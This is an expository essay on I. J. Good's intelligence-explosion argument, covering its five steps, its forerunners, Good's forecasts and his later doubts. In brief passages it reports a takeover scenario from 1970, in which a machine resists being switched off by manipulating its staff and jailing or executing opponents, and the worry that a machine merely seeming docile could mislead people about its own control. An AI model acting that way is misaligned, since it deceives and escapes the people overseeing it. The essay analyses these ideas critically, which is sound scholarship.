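# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the idea of the last invention

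## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in machines' abilities, caused by machines designing better machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician, published the standard argument for it in 1965. He concluded that the first machine to surpass people at every kind of thinking would be the last invention people need to make.

During the Second World War, Good worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, where he began as Alan Turing's assistant on the German navy's Enigma cipher (Zabell, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, 2023). He then became a leading Bayesian statistician. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which they revise as they get new evidence. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) describes him as one of the founders of modern Bayesian inference.

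### Five steps

The argument takes up three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long essay mostly about brains, memory and meaning. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine "could design even better machines". There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (the docility proviso).

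Numbered, the argument runs:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine could design better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave people far behind.
5. So the machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is docile.

Good was more confident of some of these claims than others. He uses "unquestionably" in step 4, for the claim that an explosion would follow if the machine existed. In the conclusions to the same essay, he says only that it is "more probable than not" that such a machine will be built within the twentieth century and will be the last invention. He does not repeat there the condition that the machine be docile.

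### Kinds of machine

The number of kinds of task an AI system can do is easy to confuse with how well it does them. A system can score very high on one measure and very low on the other, but Good's machine has to score high on both.

*Narrow AI* does one task or a few very similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, gives ranking web search results and playing chess as examples. A chess program is narrow however well it plays. Driving is hard and draws on several skills, but it is still one job, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement that more than 100 participants discussed at a meeting in May 2026, classes self-driving cars as narrow AI too.

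A *general-purpose tool* is a single system that handles many kinds of problems under human direction but does not surpass people at all of them. For example, a chat assistant might draft a letter of complaint, explain a tax form and repair a spreadsheet. The Singapore statement uses a similar term, "general-purpose AI", for systems that can do a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do them. That definition sets no level of skill and does not mention who directs the work. Read literally, it covers both a mediocre chat assistant and Good's machine, so discussing the argument also requires the more modest term "general-purpose tool".

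The safety report describes *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". These tasks include analysing data, writing and programming, but not physical work. Other writers set the range of tasks and the level of performance differently. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, uses plain "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*), which is much less than matching the best specialist in each field. Even the stricter definition requires less than Good described, because AGI may only equal people, while his machine far surpasses them. The words "almost all" also allow exceptions. If the hardest part of designing machines were one of them, a system could count as AGI and step 3 would not follow.

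Later writers tend to use *superintelligence* where Good wrote of ultraintelligence. Chalmers distinguishes two levels above the human one. AI+ is a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. There is no everyday example of either. A chess program that beats every human player is superhuman only at chess.

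Good compares machines with humans activity by activity, while Chalmers assumes, for simplicity, a single scale on which every system has a value. Good also assumes that the first machine is already far ahead of people when it starts to design, whereas Chalmers assumes only that it is ahead and tries to show that superintelligence would follow.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to run experiments and to train and operate models. The graphics chip in a home games computer supplies a little, and data centres full of related chips supply a great deal. Compute matters to the argument because designing an AI system involves testing designs, and each test uses compute.

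### What the steps leave unstated

Good defines his machine and then reasons about what it would do, but the definition does not show that such a machine is possible. Step 1 therefore needs support from outside the passage: some path has to lead from the machines people can build now to one that far surpasses human intelligence. Good did offer a reason for the last part of that path. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that, if people could build one at all, then "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence".

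Good's factor of two is a guess. It rests on an assumption that Chalmers states openly, that people will reach human-level AI by an *extendible method*, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, Bowden's "usual way", is a counterexample because it reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has the same problem, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning and ordinary programming to be extendible, arguing that programmers can improve almost any program in several respects. This is plausible, but it is a claim about methods that Good's definition does not settle.

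Step 2 concerns what the machine can do, but an explosion requires that it actually does it. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually, "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. This deals with a machine that objects only to being replaced, but not with one that has no interest in changing, or with owners who never set it to design work. Chalmers uses the term *defeaters* for whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He then writes "absent defeaters" into every premise, which makes the argument cleaner but leaves open how likely the defeaters are.

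For one generation of machines, step 3 is nearly a matter of plain logic. Chalmers gives the reasoning. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. People designed the first machine. So the first machine can design a second that is more intelligent than itself.

The argument needs another premise to reach a third machine. Good's definition guarantees that the first machine designs better than people do, but the second machine is designed by the first, and the definition does not guarantee that the second designs better than the first. Chalmers adds the missing premise and calls it the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps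 the most promising one to attack. There might be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

The gains might instead shrink with each generation. In an example from Chalmers, a 10% gain in intelligence produces only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, however long the series continues, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

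The argument refers to time only at step 4, in the word "explosion". Machines could improve without limit even if each generation took a century. Good's passage gives no interval. Chalmers adds the words "soon after" to his premises, reads them cautiously as "within decades", and supports them with the further assumption that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than human brains. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly, as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

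Improvements differ in how soon they take effect. Developers can use better software in further research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Good's argument moves from designing better machines to an intelligence explosion without accounting for the time needed to build them.

Step 5 assumes, without saying so, that people can trust the machine. The docility proviso requires a machine that will explain how to control it, so people would rely on the machine for advice about its own control. If it is as far ahead of people as step 1 requires, they may not be able to check that advice, and a machine that only seemed docile could give bad advice that looked good. Good recognized how much depended on this. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, suggested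 valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much (a "megakeynes"), and remarked that "the sign is uncertain". Still, the proviso is easy to miss. Chalmers quotes the passage at the head of his paper but stops just before the proviso, so a reader who first meets the argument there doesn't learn that the last invention depends on a condition.

### Three claims that often run together

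People who speak of an intelligence explosion may mean that machines will surpass human intelligence, that machines will improve machines, or that this improvement will accelerate. Good's argument combines all three claims, but some could be true without the others, so each needs its own support.

Machines could exceed human intelligence without starting an intelligence explosion. An ultraintelligent machine whose owners used it only for medical research would satisfy step 1 but start no explosion. The same is true of a machine at the upper limit of intelligence, if there is such a limit, because it could not design a more intelligent one. People sometimes confuse step 1 with the weaker claim that machines could exceed people in narrow domains. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems could become superhuman in a domain such as mathematics long before they do so generally.

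Machines also do not have to be more intelligent than people to improve machines. Engineers already use computers to design computer chips, and the better chips then run better design tools. This feedback loop includes people and does not require the kind of machine Good described. Chalmers allows that even a system well below the human level overall could, in principle, begin the progression to greater intelligence if it could improve itself or design a more intelligent successor that could do the same. He is not sure that any system below the human level could do this.

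The word "explosion" adds the third claim, which does not follow from the second. Chan and colleagues consider what happens once AI systems do all of the research that produces AI systems. Each improvement enlarges the effective research workforce, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Machines are improving machines whether progress fades, holds steady or accelerates. It fades if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and continues at the same rate if the two balance. It accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and only for as long as that lasts.

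Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether it must reach superintelligence. In a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers describes it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Chan and colleagues define it by pace alone, so a year of very rapid progress that then stalled short of superintelligence would meet their definition but not his.

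Acceleration can occur even without any gain in intelligence. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and illustrates it with an example from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of design work, and that machines take over this work and remain at human-level intelligence as they get faster. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. Continued indefinitely, this would produce infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers says that physical limits rule this out, but they may still allow a very large increase in speed.

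## How Good came to the argument, 1951 to 1998

Most of these claims had been made before Good joined them into one argument. Alan Turing made the boldest of them in a 1951 lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He thought that once machines had begun to think, it probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. The blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes these lines in a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. Turing's machines improve by learning. They do not design their successors in this passage, so he gives no reason why one improvement should lead to a larger one. Good and Turing had already discussed intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, according to the film-maker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing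 we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*.

The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to the mechanism. Machines ordinarily seem to make things simpler than themselves, as a loom makes cloth. In 1948 von Neumann proposed that this holds only below a certain level of complexity, and that above it automata (self-operating machines) could reproduce themselves or build something more complex. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949 he called this level a "critical size", above which the process could become "explosive". lukeprog considers this very close to an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann went further than Good in one respect, because he said that each automaton would produce others with more potential than itself, so the increase would continue past the second machine. But he was discussing complexity, and a more complex automaton need not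 be better at solving problems. He also did not compare his automata with people.

Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist, took up this proposal in 1952. He imagined a machine that collects parts from its surroundings, assembles a copy of itself, gives the copy its own program and releases it. Since such a machine could learn, he added, it could also make machines better adapted to their environment. But over many generations, these machines might become better adapted, for example by becoming excellent at finding parts, without becoming any better at engineering.

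In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on self-regulating machines, asked how a machine could be more intelligent than the person who designed it. Tests had found very few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200, so Ashby thought it was a poor plan to wait for a greater genius. He compared this to the Romans' shortage of physical power. The steam engine solved that problem, which breeding stronger slaves would not have done, because it let people control a large force with a small effort.

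Ashby wanted to do the same for intelligence, which he treated as the power to select the right answer from many possible ones. In his example, a man who needs a plumber hesitates between the only two he knows. Choosing between them takes one bit of selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000, so a small selection has led to a much larger one. Ashby's device, the homeostat, worked on this principle. It tried settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until four needles came to rest in the middle of their range, and nobody had worked out beforehand which settings would succeed.

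This answers the objection that a machine can do only what its designer knows how to do, which would defeat Good's argument at step 1. But Ashby wanted to use his amplifier on economic and social problems. In his design, people build the amplifier and it does not build another, so the gain comes only once.

The last forerunner comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 memorial article on von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a "singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on as before. The other forerunners mostly lack this idea of acceleration, but Ulam's account gives no cause for it and no special role to intelligent machines.

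Good supplied the connection in step 2 by counting machine design as an intellectual activity. Turing's prediction that machines will outstrip people then leads to von Neumann's series of ever more capable machines, and the series explains why progress would accelerate. Good also concluded that people could stop inventing, a conclusion none of the others had drawn in these passages.

### From a book review to a world oracle

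Good dated the idea to 1951, the year of Turing's lecture, which is earlier than his readers usually date it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he predicted an "explosive development in science" and cited two of his earlier publications for it. One was a lecture he had given at IBM. The other was a page in the 1951 volume of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, from his review of a book by Douglas Hartree, a British pioneer of computing. The citation does not show how much of the later argument Good had by then.

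The intelligence explosion is already in the IBM lecture Good gave on 17 December 1958, so Barrat dates the idea too late. In Barrat's account, IBM asked Good to assess a neural network in 1960, and the intelligence explosion "was born" when Good began to lecture on the subject two years later. Neural networks may still have prompted Good to write about the idea at length, as he told a former student in 1996.

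The lecture, which IBM printed in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed to recognize shapes. A grid of sensory points feeds a layer of units through random connections, and that layer feeds a few output units. When the perceptron gives the right answer, the trainer strengthens the units that contributed to it. Good was not greatly impressed. He complained that Rosenblatt had apparently withdrawn all his theorems and had not properly reported his experiments, and the first contribution he credited to Rosenblatt was that he "selected a good name". He still thought the approach worth pursuing, and guessed that efficient intelligent machines would eventually combine an ordinary computer with partly random networks.

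Good discusses the explosion in a single paragraph near the end. He argues that once someone has designed a machine that is "good enough", perhaps at a cost of $100 million, people can use it to design a better one. An "explosion" will then "clearly" occur, machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. Good says the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. He says the important thing is to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

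This version requires less of the first machine than the 1965 one does. The machine has to be good enough at designing machines, but it need not surpass people at anything else. Good also expected very little warning, since he thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size. He therefore valued attempts to program intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

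By 1962 he had a plan for the transition, which he published in an essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, a book he edited. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby, and only about a million of those years involved human forms. Builders could then go from the lizard to a baby and on to a baby Newton, mostly by spending more money. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". In a note he defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever happened in any science.

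The essay is more political than the lecture. Good expected the machines to eliminate disease, causing overpopulation, and to design efficient robots, causing unemployment. They would have to compensate by making useful political and economic suggestions. He wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. He gave no reason why either government would allow it.

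Good thought it more likely than not that machines had no ceiling, but he also considered that he might be wrong. They might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for jobs such as finding information, which need a very large memory and only a little intelligence. In that case, he looked to the selective breeding of human geniuses for explosive progress. In brackets after the essay, an editor of the book added that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The example now looks weak, but the doubt is about the difficulty of the problems rather than the ability of the machine, and Good does not address it in his argument.

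### The machine he had in mind

Good developed the 1965 paper from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Most of the rest discusses how such a machine might be structured internally. Good expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network that was "ultraparallel", meaning that a great many of its parts would work at once.

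Good reasoned from the human brain, whose cortex has about five billion neurons, each very slow by electronic standards. He thought computers might eventually send pulses about a million times as fast. The brain compensates by working in parallel, far more than any computer of the time did. Good therefore thought it fairly probable that the machine would need to be parallel too, although he allowed that reliable components might need fewer operations. Since wiring so many parts together would be difficult, he suggested fitting them with tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two artificial neurons would be connected when they were tuned to the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger. An ordinary computer, with a large information store alongside it, would handle the more formal operations.

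People would teach this machine much as they teach a child, with reward and punishment, which Good called positive and negative reinforcement. He thought the teaching would be easier if the machine had something of a robot body, because what a robot does is concrete. The machine would also need to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He suspected that scientific imagination depends more on natural language than on formal logic.

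Good adapted a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb to explain how such a network could remember and understand. In 1949 Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a *cell assembly*, a large group of neurons that keep one another active for a moment. In Good's version, an assembly lasts about half a second and often stands for a word or a familiar phrase. While active, it suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex, so only one assembly dominates at a time. Each neuron belongs to many assemblies.

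Good added the *subassembly*, a smaller and more tightly connected group within an assembly. When an assembly breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help to determine which assembly comes next. He illustrated this with the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Aitken cannot work out the next digit from the last one alone, because a 5 comes before a 9 at one point and before a 3 soon afterwards. The last six digits are enough, provided that no run of six occurs twice in the stretch he has learned. The digit after 415926, for instance, is 5. Just after he says the 6, most of its subassemblies are still active, but only the longest-lasting ones remain from the 4. The mixture of active subassemblies reflects which digits he has said and how long ago, and it is different at every point.

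Good also used the theory to explain meaning. A statement's meaning to the person who hears it lies largely in the subassemblies it leaves active, and two statements are close in meaning if they leave similar sets active or have similar effects. He argued that storing meanings instead of wordings saves an enormous amount of equipment. If every proposition could be expressed in 100 ways, a brain that stored wordings would need 100 times as many entries. To link two propositions, it would have to link every wording of one with every wording of the other, which would take 10,000 links instead of one.

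Good also estimated how many neurons a single word involves. He borrowed the method from a filing system called superimposed coding, which he had already compared with the brain in the IBM lecture. Each card in the file has *N* places where a clerk can punch a hole. Every index term, such as "chess", has its own *v* places, which the designer picks at random, and a card carries the holes for all *m* terms that describe the document. The chance that a given place is still unpunched after *m* terms is (1 − *v*/*N*)^*m*. The cards can differ from each other most when about half the places have holes, so Good set this chance at one half, which gives

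*v* = (1 − 2^(−1/*m*)) *N*.

Good set *m* at 20, because "twenty questions" is a reasonably fair game, which made *v* about a thirtieth of *N*. If the brain is equally economical, a word involves about a thirtieth of the cortex, or roughly 170 million neurons. Good said this estimate was not much better than a guess.

The networks behind today's language models resemble this picture. They are very large, run on highly parallel hardware, and store what they learn in the strengths of connections between simple units. They represent each word with many units, each of which also helps to represent many other things, and statements with similar meanings tend to produce similar patterns. They choose each new word based on what came before it, as Aitken chooses digits in Good's account. Good also expected that money and size could make up for poor design. He guessed that a well-designed machine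 with 10^9 components and a carelessly designed one with 10^13 might be equally capable of becoming ultraintelligent. Developers have since relied heavily on size, though they have also improved the designs.

Today's networks learn quite differently from the one Good proposed. In his scheme, each connection has a few possible strengths. It has a small chance of moving up a step when it has helped to make another neuron fire or to hold it back, and a small chance of moving down a step when it has been idle for a while. Today's developers use backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the network's error. Their software then adjusts all the connections to reduce the error. Good put demonstration and reward before conversation in the machine's education, while developers usually start by training a language model to predict enormous quantities of text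 and use rewards later. Today's artificial neurons are not connected by radio, and a language model can consult its recent text instead of depending on a fading trace of activity.

Good picked a promising route at a time when, as he noted in the IBM lecture, most of the work was going into programs that imitated intelligent behaviour without copying the brain. This is some evidence that he had good judgement about how people might build the machine in step 1. The rest of the argument, steps 2 to 5, would apply equally to an ultraintelligent machine without a neural network.

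### What the machine would be worth

Good knew that his machine would be expensive, and he tried to show that it would be worth the money even if the project was almost certain to fail. He valued the machine at a megakeynes, or £10^17, which is a million times the estimated value of Keynes (£10^11), because he thought it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

Simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost about $100 billion, at $10 for each of ten billion artificial neurons. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, which he called a "millikeynes" because it was a thousandth of Keynes's value. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, this would pay for less than a third of one per cent of the full simulation. He joked that even this amount might be difficult to raise without first building the machine.

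On these figures the break-even point is easy to find. Spending £10^8 for a chance *p* of gaining £10^17 breaks even when

*p* × 10^17 = 10^8, so *p* = 10^−9.

A millikeynes, or £100 million, is therefore a fair price for one chance in a thousand million of success. The full simulation would cost about £36,000 million and break even at roughly one chance in 2.8 million. Strictly, *p* has to be the amount by which the spending raises the chance of success. If someone else would build the machine anyway, spending £100 million might raise that chance by almost nothing.

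The conclusion depends almost entirely on the figure of a million, which Good says only "might not be extravagant". A more serious difficulty is that, as he himself remarks, the sign is uncertain. The calculation above counts every success as a gain. Suppose that a machine, once built, turns out well with probability *q*, and otherwise does as much harm as a good one would do good. Its expected value is then (2*q* − 1) × £10^17. If *q* is 60%, the project still looks like a bargain, with a break-even chance of success of one in 200 million. If *q* is 50%, the expected value is zero and no chance of success can justify any expense, while below 50%, raising the chance of success makes the project worse.

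With so much at stake, people also have a reason to spend money on raising *q*. In the 1965 paper, Good mentioned the danger briefly and mainly argued for building the machine. Five years later he gave the danger more space.

### From survival to extinction

In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good emphasized both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. He argued in the paper that even if the chance of such a machine soon was small, the consequences "would be so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to discuss them. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

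The extracts in lukeprog's timeline include Good's answer to people who thought they could always switch the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, he wrote, choosing well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed later. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. The story assumes that people would take the machine's advice about staffing, but the machine does not need to use force until very late, after robots have replaced the operators who could have switched it off.

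He also asked how bad the worst outcome would be. If machines replaced people and could not be conscious, there would be "only a zombie world", complex and apparently pointless. Good gave such a world a utility of zero, which ranked it above many past human societies. He thought those societies had negative utility, because most people lived in misery while a few lived in pomp. The 1965 paper, by contrast, opens with human survival as the whole purpose of the project. In 1982 Good still did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine before knowing how to make it ethical, and then asking it about the relevant problems, since philosophers had failed to settle them in 2,500 years.

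Good's last known comment on the argument dates from 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. He submitted a short third-person biography of himself, which nobody read out at the ceremony. His former assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat. In it Good quotes the first sentence of the 1965 paper, says that he wrote it during the Cold War, and adds that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks that we cannot prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and that "we are lemmings".

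Barrat calls this a U-turn. It does reverse the sentence about survival, but Good had been writing about the extermination of the human race since the IBM lecture and about machines that execute their opponents since 1970. He also does not take back any of the five steps. If the machines are going to take over, the steps that lead to machines far ahead of people must be broadly right. But he gave up his confidence that people would manage the transition. In 1962 he had expected an American machine and a Russian machine to merge peacefully, and by 1998 he thought that competition between countries would lead to disaster. The note is only a few sentences long and uses the word "suspects", so it is weak evidence of a worked-out position. Still, at the end of his life Good seems to have come close to accepting his reasoning about an explosion while opposing building the machine, which shows that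 a person can hold both views.

### The dates

Good attached a date to the argument in each of his four main texts on it.

| Text | Forecast | What he expected by then |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 (lecture of December 1958) | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, so between about 1972 and the end of 1988 | "a really useful" artificial brain |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | The explosion in science and the machines that follow it |
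| Good, 1965 | More probable than not before the end of the twentieth century | An ultraintelligent machine that is the last invention people need make |
| Good, 1970 | Within a few decades | An ultraintelligent machine |

The forecasts of 1959 and 1962 agree, since 20 years from the lecture is 1978. By the time Good finished the 1965 paper, he had chosen a later date. He now expected the joint achievements of people and computers by about 1980 to attract large grants for further work, so the machine would have to come after that. The writer Vernor Vinge quoted the twentieth-century forecast alongside the passage about the explosion in his 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, when Good's deadline was only a few years away.

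All these forecasts failed. By 1988 nobody had an artificial brain of the kind Good described, there was no explosion in science in 1978, and the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. "A few decades" from 1970 is vaguer, but on any ordinary reading they have also passed. Only a condition that Good attached to the 1959 forecast is still open. He gave his 20 years on the assumption that someone would build the artificial brain within a century, which he thought more likely than not, and that century runs until 2058.

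Good's forecasts were all too early, and they relied on much the same reasoning. This makes the 1965 forecast hard to excuse on the ground that "more probable than not" allows for failure, as a 60% chance allows for being wrong four times in ten. He compared the number of neurons in the brain with the speed and price of future electronics, and assumed that people would be able to work out the design and teach the machine the rest. Even the electronics came later than he expected. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and ordinary processors reached a billion only around 2000.

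The failures do not refute the argument. Steps 2 to 5 describe what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed, so its absence in 2000 did not test them. Step 1 is the claim that people can build the machine at some point, so a late one would still satisfy it.

Good's missed dates count against his judgement of how hard it is to build the machine (step 1). Each decade without the machine is also weak evidence that the task is harder than he thought, or even impossible. His other guesses about step 1, such as the claim that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary intelligence, rest on the same kind of rough comparison and deserve the same caution. Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who studied predictions about AI, found that they ranged from claims that it is impossible to claims that it is imminent. He points out that warnings about dangerous AI are predictions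 too, so anyone who relies on them needs to know how reliable such predictions are. The same applies to the word "unquestionably", which Good used about the explosion in 1962, in the same essay in which he guessed that everything would happen by 1978.

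## From solving many problems to surpassing people at all of them

Good's machine has to far surpass every person in every intellectual activity. Since his definition says "any man however clever", the machine has to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best translator at translation, which no single person could do. Read literally, the definition is impossible to satisfy, because some activities leave no room for improvement. For example, two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine could far surpass a careful player. Good presumably meant activities that could be done better than people do them, which include designing machines.

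Around 1960, programs performed well only in very narrow areas. In 1962, Good gave the example of a program that proved the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by showing that the triangle is congruent to its mirror image. He thought this proof was better than anything the programmers would have come up with. The proof is elegant (Pappus of Alexandria had found it in the fourth century), but a program that proves geometry theorems can do nothing else.

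### A program for many problems

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, the first program designed to solve many kinds of problem. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it and was dated 30 December, thirteen days after Good's IBM lecture. Earlier programs had mixed knowledge of chess or logic with the method of solving problems. GPS kept the two separate, so that one method could work on any problem stated in the right form.

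The method is *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current state of the problem with the goal, picks a difference, and looks in a table for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it cannot use the operation yet, making the operation usable becomes a new goal.

A small puzzle in logic shows how this works. GPS has to turn the statement "It is raining, and if Paul is not in, then Queenie is in" into "Queenie or Paul is in, and it is raining". It has three rules for rewriting a statement without changing whether it is true:

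- *Swap*: "A and B" can become "B and A", and "A or B" can become "B or A".
- *De Morgan's rule*: "A or B" can become "not (not A and not B)", or the reverse.
- *Conditional*: "if A, then B" can become "not A, or B".

It also has a table that links differences to rules.

| Difference | Rules to try, in order |
|---|---|
| The parts are in a different order | Swap |
| The connecting word is different | De Morgan's rule, then conditional |

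The solution takes four steps:

1. The rain comes first in the given statement and last in the target. This is a difference in order, so the program swaps the two halves: "If Paul is not in, then Queenie is in, and it is raining."
2. The halves about Paul and Queenie now have different connecting words, "if" and "or". The table offers De Morgan's rule, which does not work on an "if". The program would have to remove the "if" first, and that is no easier than the goal it already has, so it drops this idea.
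3. It tries the next rule for the same difference. The conditional rule gives "Paul or Queenie is in, and it is raining."
4. Only the order of the names is still different. The program swaps them, finds that the result is identical to the target, and stops.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a page on an instructional design website, reproduces part of the program's own record of this proof, which uses letters instead of sentences and has 16 goals.

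GPS chose the steps, but people had already decided how to write the statements down, supplied the rules, listed the kinds of difference and filled in the table. For a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, someone had to do all this again and decide what counts as a position, a move and a difference. George Ernst and Newell later applied GPS to eleven kinds of task, including simple integration and the Tower of Hanoi, but a person had to prepare each one.

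The hardest part of solving a problem is often preparing it. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain. A program that represents the problem as placements of dominoes must search an enormous number of possibilities. A person who thinks of the colours sees at once that the dominoes can't cover the board. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. GPS had no way of detecting that the colours mattered.

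So GPS could solve more than one kind of problem, but only at a low level, and its range depended on the people who prepared its problems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later attacked the idea that such programs were a first step toward general intelligence.

Good thought a great deal depended on whether people could program a computer in "ordinary typed language". He expected this to become possible if and only if machines could translate almost perfectly, because both would require a deep analysis of meaning. Today's language models accept a puzzle in plain English and form their own representation of it, so nobody has to draw up a table of differences. This removes the main limit on the range of problems GPS could handle, but it does not by itself make a machine better at solving them.

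### The gap as Good saw it

Good thought that no artificial brain below a critical size would be really useful. This idea left little room for a period of general-purpose tools, and it was why he expected a short transition. It turned out to be wrong. Translation software, speech recognition and chat assistants all became useful to millions of people without an ultraintelligent machine following immediately. The transition could still be short for some other reason.

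Good's 1962 ladder runs from a lizard to a baby Newton. He expected the last step to add only a small percentage to the cost, which puts most of the difficulty below the human level. In 1965 he allowed for the last step to double the cost, but the target was then ultraintelligence, which is higher than Newton.

Good wrote that even if machines stopped improving at some ceiling, they would still transform scientific research and trading. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of this work would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards". This is the best description of a general-purpose tool in Good's writing, and it fits the chat assistants of the early 2020s well, sixty years early. But the resemblance does not show whether the ceiling exists, because a system could match the description either at a ceiling or while still improving.

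### Would double the cost be enough?

The doubled-cost claim assumes that ability depends mainly on the amount of machinery, and that a design that works at one size will still work at twice the size. Good knew the second assumption might fail. In a note to the 1962 essay, he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organize, like an overgrown company, and become "mentally unbalanced". That would explain why people connect genius with madness, and why humans are not much more intelligent than they are.

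He preferred other explanations. Geniuses and madmen have often suffered bad treatment in childhood. Human heads may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy, and bodies about as tall as their bones allow. If so, the skeleton limits the size of the human brain but would not limit a machine. This is a reasonable argument that a larger brain could work, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent a brain twice the size would be.

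Differences between people suggest a modest answer. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-Analysis of Associations Between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences*, combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Brain volumes vary by roughly 10% (one standard deviation) around the average, so a brain of double the volume is about ten standard deviations above it. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. If the correlation held that far out, the doubled brain would gain about

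0.24 × 10 × 15 = 36 points.

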